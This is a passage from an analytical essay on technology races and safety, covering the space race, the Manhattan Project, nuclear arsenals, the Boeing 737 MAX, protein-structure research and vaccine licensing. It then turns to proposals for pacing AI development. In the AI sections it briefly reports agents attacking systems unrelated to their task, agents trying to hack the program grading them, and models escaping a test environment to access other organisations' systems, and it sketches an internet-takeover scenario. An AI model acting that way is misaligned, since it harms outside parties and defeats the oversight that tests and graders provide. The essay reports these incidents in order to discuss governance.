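Early in the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for "firsts". The Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, the first man in 1961 and the first woman in 1963, and after each success attention moved to the next goal. In 1964 the next goal was to launch a crew of more than one. The Americans were preparing a two-seat capsule, Gemini, and Soviet leaders wanted to fly three people before Gemini was ready.

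Soviet engineers adapted the Vostok capsule, which had carried one cosmonaut at a time, to carry three. The men fitted only without spacesuits or ejection seats, and they would have had no escape if the rocket had failed early in the launch. Voskhod 1 flew for a day in October 1964, after one uncrewed test flight, and landed safely. The flight only had to succeed once to count as a first, and the public could see that the crew was larger without seeing what the engineers had removed to make room.

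President Kennedy tried to give the space race a clear finish line. In April 1961, days after the first human spaceflight, he asked his vice president to find a space project that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, which would largely cancel their lead. In May, Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The Americans thought they were racing the Soviets there, but the Soviet government didn't approve its own landing programme until August 1964, three years later, and it kept the decision secret.

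The Apollo programme had a clear goal, but three astronauts still died on 27 January 1967 in a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal on the ground. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and it opened inwards. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

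NASA's review board suspected an electrical arc but never established exactly what started the fire. It found deficiencies in design, workmanship and quality control. The contractor had delivered the capsule with 113 significant planned changes incomplete. That suggests haste, but the deadline was not the only cause. NASA had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights without a fire. The astronaut Frank Borman told Congress that the underlying problem was a failure of imagination, since nobody had thought a ground test was dangerous.

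In April 1967, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. The Soviets had not flown a crew for two years, and all three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had failed. They still planned for Soyuz 1 to dock with a second ship and exchange crew. The official investigation blamed the container that held the main parachute. Accounts differ on how hard Soviet leaders pressed for the launch, but the decision to put a man on board after three failed tests is hard to explain without some kind of pressure.

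Both countries then stopped flying crews. NASA paused for 20 months while it redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere used on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, five months before its end-of-decade deadline. That deadline left time for a long repair, which would have set NASA back in a race for the next "first". But the Soviets paused for 18 months without a public deadline, so the shock of the deaths may explain both pauses.

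NASA became bolder again as the finish approached. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, although engines had failed on the rocket's previous test. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence had reported that the Soviets might fly around the Moon first. Vickers's model of a race with a known number of stages predicts a similar burst of effort near the end.

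### The Manhattan Project

For many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb, winning meant having one before Hitler did, but they couldn't tell how far Germany had got. In 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time to use it in the war. According to FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one. By the same account, they made no intense effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what the British told them. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

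The physicist Joseph Rotblat had doubted for some time that Germany could match the enormous effort he saw at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He said he stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before, he resigned. According to *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

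The other scientists kept working. CERN Courier describes a race against the clock to assemble the bombs in 1944, even though Germany was close to defeat and Japan was widely known to lack the resources to build one. In the 1985 essay excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for continuing was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

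The aim had also changed, or had never been quite what the scientists thought. Officials had reasons to finish the bomb that did not depend on a German rival. Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was writing forty years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after taking charge in 1942. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. In March 1945 a senior official, James Byrnes, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring a relentless investigation of the money spent.

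J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory had never pushed harder for speed than after Germany surrendered. President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, and the army tested the first bomb in New Mexico the day before the conference opened. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate nearby ranches, but it didn't warn the residents or move anyone, even though fallout reached their land. In 2010 a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that earlier assessments had ignored the radiation residents took in through air, water and food.

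Competitors can apparently keep the habits of a race long after it is over. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946. Japan had already announced its surrender, and no rival was close to having a bomb. Both men were moving pieces of material around the core by hand to see how close it came to a chain reaction. The laboratory switched to remote control only after the second accident.

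Secrecy made it harder for scientists on the Manhattan Project to reconsider their work. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), Joseph Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and his friend James Chadwick, who led the project's British scientists, saw a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of spying. Many of his colleagues therefore never heard the argument for stopping from the one person who had acted on it.

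### The American and Soviet arsenals

The nuclear competition that followed had no finish line, and each side judged its position by estimating what the other had. In 1958 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Kennedy campaigned for president on a supposed "missile gap". By September 1961 the agencies had used satellite photographs to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now think the true number was about four.

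The United States built 1,054 such missiles anyway. McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, conceded in a 1967 speech that the country had more weapons than it needed. He said planners had not known what the Soviets intended and had prepared for the worst. The American stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, when it reached roughly 40,000.

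Accidents came from the effort to keep nuclear weapons ready for use as well as from the number of weapons. A nuclear weapon must always work when a government orders its use and must never explode otherwise, but measures that serve one aim can harm the other. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept about a dozen armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The flights continued until another armed bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968. By then the United States had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, so it needed the flights less.

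In the Soviet Union, the pressure to have a working missile led to a much deadlier accident. In October 1960, a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, developed faults on its launch pad. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the revolution in November, so technicians repaired it without draining the fuel. An engine ignited, and the explosion killed at least 78 people, including Nedelin. A government commission led by Leonid Brezhnev found that the managers had been overconfident and had let far too many people stay near the missile. It punished nobody because it judged that those responsible had already suffered enough. The government hid the cause of the deaths for almost three decades.

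Some dangers came from deliberate design choices. In 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of American nuclear weapons. They found that designers had used ordinary high explosive in the warhead for a new submarine missile, although a much less accident-prone explosive existed. The safer explosive was heavier, so it would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. The panel also reported that an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely in some weapons than experts had believed. It called for giving safety higher priority now that the Cold War was ending.

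Treaties eventually capped parts of the competition.

| Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | 1,710 missile launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, with no limit on warheads |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each |

The 1972 ceiling on missile launchers shifted the competition to warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and each side's strategic warhead count more than doubled during the 1970s. Later treaties also limited warheads, and both sides made deep cuts. New START expired in February 2026.

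The United States and the Soviet Union also showed restraint that no treaty required. The American stockpile had fallen to about 23,000 warheads by 1986, mostly because the military retired old short-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took bombers off alert without waiting for an agreement, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days. Rivals in an endless race can therefore show restraint together, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But it took them more than forty years, and the deepest cuts came when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the political reasons for the rivalry had weakened.

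### Boeing and Airbus

Airliner manufacturers also compete without a finish line, because they can win or lose orders every year. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines, and promised that it would use up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing first planned to respond with an entirely new aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing changed its plan in the spring of 2011, when the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that the airline was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided instead to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

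The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

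Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every aircraft if regulators required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the new model. With 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective, and it influenced several safety decisions:

- In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training.
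- The same year managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later the US aviation regulator, the FAA, agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about this test.

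The competition had no end, but Boeing set its staff many deadlines. Managers kept a clock in a conference room counting down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that schedule pressure was damaging quality. When he said that the military would halt production over such problems, the general manager allegedly replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization".

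Financially, these choices look bad in hindsight. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. Avoiding that discount was worth the risk only if doing so raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. Boeing had thousands of orders and decades of future sales to protect. If endless races encourage restraint, that should have made it careful.

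The incentive to protect future profits may have failed at Boeing partly because the people making the decisions didn't know what threatened those profits. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the MCAS redesign, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly.

Rivalry with Airbus is only part of the explanation. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed production pressure, but also faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight. The FAA let Boeing employees do some of its certification work, and in a 2016 company survey 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure". Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), including poor pilot training (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design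 flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

Competition appears to have exposed weaknesses that Boeing already had. The company had enough money to test the 737 MAX, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Investigators traced battery fires on its 787 in 2013 to failures of design and oversight similar to those behind the MAX crashes. Airbus, in the same rivalry, also put new engines on an older model, but without a comparable disaster.

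### Protein structures

There are too few aircraft and spacecraft to measure how much a race reduces quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, could measure this in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores each one for how well it fits the experimental data. The finish line is clear, because the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. But laboratories work in secret, so a team often doesn't know whether it has a rival or how close that rival is.

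Scientists who finish first gain an advantage, but those who finish second still get some of the credit. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that teams beaten to a protein structure received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals.

To see whether this prize makes scientists rush, Hill and Stein estimated how rewarding each protein looked before anyone solved it. They used features such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. In a sample of 20,434 newly solved structures, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

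Among ordinary university and industry laboratories, teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other on promising proteins than on unpromising ones. They finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A gap of that size would put an average promising structure below roughly three quarters of the unpromising ones.

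Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arose because promising proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity shrank the gap by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists chose fashionable topics. In that comparison, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained, while the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

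The most useful comparison is with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care much less about being first, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If structures of promising proteins were of lower quality only because those proteins were harder to work with, these groups should have had the same trouble with them.

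| Promising compared with unpromising proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | About 2.5 months shorter | Nearly 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | About 0.3 lower |

The difference between the columns is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition, a little over four months and 0.4 standard deviations in quality. They consider the quality figure conservative because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. The comparison would be misleading if the two kinds of laboratory differed in some other way that mattered more for promising proteins.

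A survey experiment found a similar pattern. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival was almost certainly working on it. These scientists expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they had no rival. They also planned 3.4 percent fewer checks, a much smaller drop than the drop in time. Results in most other fields were similar. Scientists may have understated how much they would cut corners, since few people like to admit to careless work.

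Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A poor protein structure can stay in a database until somebody improves it, so the harm is far easier to reverse than that of a crash or a nuclear accident.

### Separating the finish line from everything else

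People cut corners in all five cases, and safety was not consistently better in races with clearer finish lines. Each case also complicates at least one tempting conclusion.

| Case | What it supports | What it embarrasses |
|---|---|---|
| Space race | Rivals can be in different races without knowing it | The belief that a clear line protects safety |
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a rival's unseen progress can start a race | The belief that learning the truth about the rival will end it |
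| Nuclear arsenals | An endless race can keep risks high for decades | The belief that its pressure can never ease |
| Boeing and Airbus | Rivalry over position can wear down precautions | The belief that future profits are enough to make a firm careful |
| Protein structures | A prize for being first makes people rush | The belief that the lack of a finish is what causes haste |

Every case in the table involved secrecy, so secrecy can't explain why one went worse than another, but it did harm in two ways. It hid rivals from each other, as in the missile gap and the protein laboratories. It also hid risks from people who might have objected, such as the FAA officials who didn't know about the MCAS redesign. A clearer finish line would not have told those officials about the redesign. Better information about a rival did not reliably help either, since the United States kept building missiles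 after its satellites had shown that the gap was imaginary.

Many of the deadlines were political. Nedelin was under pressure to launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, Truman wanted the atomic bomb tested in time for the Potsdam Conference, and Kennedy had promised a moon landing by the end of the decade. Boeing used a countdown clock even though its rivalry with Airbus had no end. Competitions without a finish line therefore still contain many deadlines, and some of the worst decisions came just before one. This makes it hard to say whether the open-ended rivalry or the nearest deadline caused the haste.

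The influence of money is the easiest to isolate because structural genomics groups did similar work to other laboratories but had less to gain from being first. The finish line was equally clear to both, however, so even this best-measured case supports the claim that prizes cause haste, which most of the models already assume. It provides no evidence about what happens when the finish line is hidden or missing.

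Five hand-picked cases cannot establish how often races damage safety. Four of them are famous partly because people died or might have died in enormous numbers, and investigators rarely write long reports about competitions in which nothing went wrong. A fair estimate would need a list of technology races chosen without regard to how they ended. The list would have to include Airbus as well as Boeing, and the makers of medicines and vaccines, who race toward a finish line set by a regulator.

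## Whether rules can supply a finish line

A law, a contract or a public promise might give a race a finish line it otherwise lacks. The law does this for drug makers, for example. Whether a finish line makes competitors more careful depends on who decides that one of them has reached it, whether rivals can see that decision, and whether reaching it requires evidence of safety or only speed.

### A licence to sell vaccines

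In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

Companies usually collect this evidence in three stages. In phase 1, they look for obvious harm in a few dozen volunteers, and in phase 2, they test doses in hundreds. In phase 3, they compare the product with a placebo in thousands of people, enough to show whether it prevents disease and to reveal less common side effects.

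The competition for a COVID-19 vaccine shows what happens when governments put the line in different places.

| Vaccine | Phase 3 began | Clearance | Volunteers in the trials behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | 7 September 2020 | Russia, 11 August 2020 | 76 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | Britain, 2 December; United States, 11 December; European Union, 21 December 2020 | About 43,500 |
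| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | United States, 18 December 2020; European Union, 6 January 2021 | About 30,400 |

Russia registered Sputnik V, named after the 1957 satellite, four weeks before its phase 3 trial began. President Putin announced it as the world's first registered COVID-19 vaccine. The certificate didn't allow wide use until January 2021, so registration initially brought Russia little except the claim to be first. Even that claim depended on how "first" was defined, because China had cleared a vaccine for its soldiers in June.

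The US FDA published its requirements for Covid-19 vaccines in advance. In June 2020 it said a vaccine should reduce disease by at least 50 percent. In October it added that companies should have followed at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The White House resisted the second requirement, which made a decision before the November election very unlikely, but the FDA published it anyway. In September nine competing manufacturers had promised not to seek approval until they had phase 3 results. They probably had a commercial reason too, since a vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell.

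Making approval the finish line didn't make the vaccine race slow. Pfizer got from its first phase 3 injection to American clearance in four and a half months. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived, so companies could hurry without skipping the trial. The first company also didn't take the whole market. Moderna was cleared in the United States a week after Pfizer and still sold hundreds of millions of doses. Several competitors can get a licence, so a company loses much less by coming second than it would in a patent race.

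Interim results from Sputnik V's own trial put its efficacy at 91.6 percent in February 2021, although outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. Russia's gamble on 76 volunteers doesn't seem to have caused a medical disaster, but nobody could have known that in August 2020. The European Medicines Agency began a review in March 2021 and never authorised the vaccine. In a Levada Center poll published that month, 62 percent of Russians said they didn't want it, though many Russians distrusted vaccines in general.

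### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

AI companies have tried to create a finish line by making promises. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

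The promise in OpenAI's Charter applies to the stage at which Vickers's competitors, who could count the stages left, worked hardest. It would remove the prize for overtaking a careful leader. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it would lose its independence if it decided that it was. The Charter is a statement of principles, not a contract with rivals, so they have no obvious way to enforce it.

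Even an honest company would struggle to apply the trigger without a clear finish line. Suppose a rival has the same chance of success every month. Its chance over two years passes one half when the monthly chance is about 2.8 percent. A company that estimates 2 percent a month gets 38 percent over two years and keeps competing, but if it estimates 4 percent, it gets 62 percent and stops. No test of today's systems could settle a disagreement that small. OpenAI would also have to judge the rival's values and unreleased work.

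OpenAI's promise to help a rival is also hard to apply when competitors are close together. If OpenAI and a rival a few months apart each had a 60 percent chance of success within two years, both would be near the finish line, and OpenAI could say that the rival wasn't going to get there first. The promise is easiest to apply when a rival has a long lead, but OpenAI's help would matter least then.

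OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) still describes OpenAI as Anthropic's main competitor.

### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft also used the term AGI, but for a different purpose. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The Charter gives OpenAI a reason to deny that a rival is close to AGI, whereas this clause gave it a reason to declare early that it had reached AGI itself, because Microsoft would then lose its claim on the most valuable system.

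The two companies tried several ways to make the line easier to identify. The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement from the previous year defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had developed systems that could earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. This definition had no connection with safety. Progress towards a profit figure is easier to check than general intelligence, but the definition still depended on what a system was capable of earning.

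In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI.

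An amendment in April 2026 also stopped the payments from depending on AGI. OpenAI now shares revenue until 2030 whatever its technical progress, up to a total cap. Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake spent years trying to define a finish line they couldn't see, and mostly replaced it with dates. Dates are easy for both companies to verify, but they don't measure whether the technology is ready.

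### Limits on speed

Another approach is to leave the finish undefined and limit how fast competitors approach it. Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that by October it had given six people from METR such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

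Part of Amodei's reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. But Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

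Anthropic has started with a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from the level that worries him. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are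 upper limits because a company can continue its research with older models during each wait.

A waiting period is easy to verify, at least for an evaluator inside the company, but it expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. It also applies to each model separately, so a company that reaches a given capability in two steps waits 28 days, while one that does so in one larger step waits 14, even though the larger step may be harder to test. Arms-control ceilings on missile launchers had a similar flaw, since they pushed the superpowers to put more warheads on each missile.

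Longer limits on everyone could achieve much more. In Gan's model, a shared rule that delays the arrival of the most capable systems by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Such a rule would need monitoring, like any other agreement to hold back.

### Audits that leave speed alone

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

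Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
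- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

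The accord doesn't create a finish line. The outside auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The company also doesn't have to publish the results, so its rivals may never learn how it did.

Gan estimates how much the accord could achieve if its audits made companies devote more computing to safety. When every laboratory in his model raises the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The drop is limited partly because the laboratories feel safer and race harder, putting 75 percent of their computing into capabilities instead of 50. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would again speed up, losing 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

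A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit from a two-page voluntary agreement. Gan's model also leaves out the quality of the audits, and competitors that later wanted a speed limit would need people inside each company who could check it. But nothing in the accord reduces what a company gains by arriving first. In the model, the race slows only if a rule on speed binds everyone or if every advance is published immediately, so that no laboratory can get ahead. Real publication falls well short of this and would also help foreign rivals.

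### Approval before release

The closest AI equivalent of a medicine licence is Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and states could keep stronger laws. The proposal was not law as of 4 December 2026. Schiff had earlier argued for binding rules in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), which called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted Congress to require them at every company.

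Under such a law, a regulator would decide which companies had crossed the finish line, and rivals would learn the result when a model went on sale. A company could no longer gain a few months of sales by skipping the tests.

A check at release may come too late, however. An untested medicine does most of its harm after people start taking it, so a check before sale protects nearly everyone, but AI can do harm before release. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got from a testing environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A rule on release would not have prevented them. It could even encourage a company to keep its best system private and use it to build the next one, which would hide more of the race. Amodei's waiting period applies to that internal use, so the two rules cover different dangers.

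Critics also worry that such rules protect companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has acknowledged accusations of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit one's business. His promise that pacing needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage" is unlikely to reassure anyone trying to catch up.

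Governments might reduce this problem for new AI companies by helping to pay for safety testing, as the US did for vaccines. A phase 3 vaccine trial costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a small company may not have. Moderna had never brought a product to market before 2020, but it could compete because the US government helped pay for its trial.

One counterargument is that fewer competitors may be safer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories racing, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A rule that kept newcomers out might therefore reduce the danger, even if the people who wrote it only wanted to protect their profits. But the model leaves out prices and the losses of everyone outside the laboratories, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the concentration of power in a few hands among the dangers of AI.

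Agreements among the leaders may also violate antitrust law. Gan notes this concern about the White House Accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. He thinks his model supports treating rules about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law.

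### When a threshold becomes a target

The main objection to setting a finish line by rule is that competitors may start racing towards it. Companies may have different goals until a government names a capability. That capability then becomes their shared goal, and the first company to reach it can advertise having done so.

The effect of a finish line on incentives depends on what happens to a company that reaches it. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft would have released OpenAI from its obligations at AGI, which made reaching AGI more attractive. The European Union's AI Act instead places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, because it presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. A company has no reason to hurry towards that threshold and may stop just below it, which could be a problem if the model were dangerous anyway.

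Supporters of licensing reply that the finish line can be a standard of evidence instead of a level of capability. To win, a company then has to be the first to show that its system is safe. Such a standard could also help when nobody knows where danger begins. In the climate experiments, players lost their main reason for restraint when they didn't know where the threshold was. A licence gives companies a known threshold, which they can't cross without evidence of safety.

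This works only if the regulator can recognise weak evidence. Suppose each month of earlier release is worth 10 to a laboratory. A laboratory that cuts a month from its tests gains 10 if the regulator accepts the results, and loses 40 if the regulator rejects them and makes it start again. Cutting the month is profitable on average if the chance of rejection is below 20 percent. A regulator that catches only one in ten weak applications therefore still rewards cutting corners, but if it catches half of them, careful testing becomes the faster route to market.

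Vaccine regulators could compare infections in two large groups of people, but AI regulators have no measurement as convincing. The system they are testing may also interfere with the test. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents tried to hack the program grading them. Until researchers can measure safety better, companies competing to pass a test may get good at passing it without making their systems much safer.

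Amodei hopes companies will compete to exceed such standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic leads by building powerful AI quickly, so its rivals copy the speed as well as the safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

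A finish line based on evidence is also only as strict as the least strict government that can grant a licence. When Russia approved Sputnik V early, European regulators could protect their own citizens by withholding approval. But withholding approval would not give them the same protection from an AI system that another government had approved too early, if its failure spread across borders.
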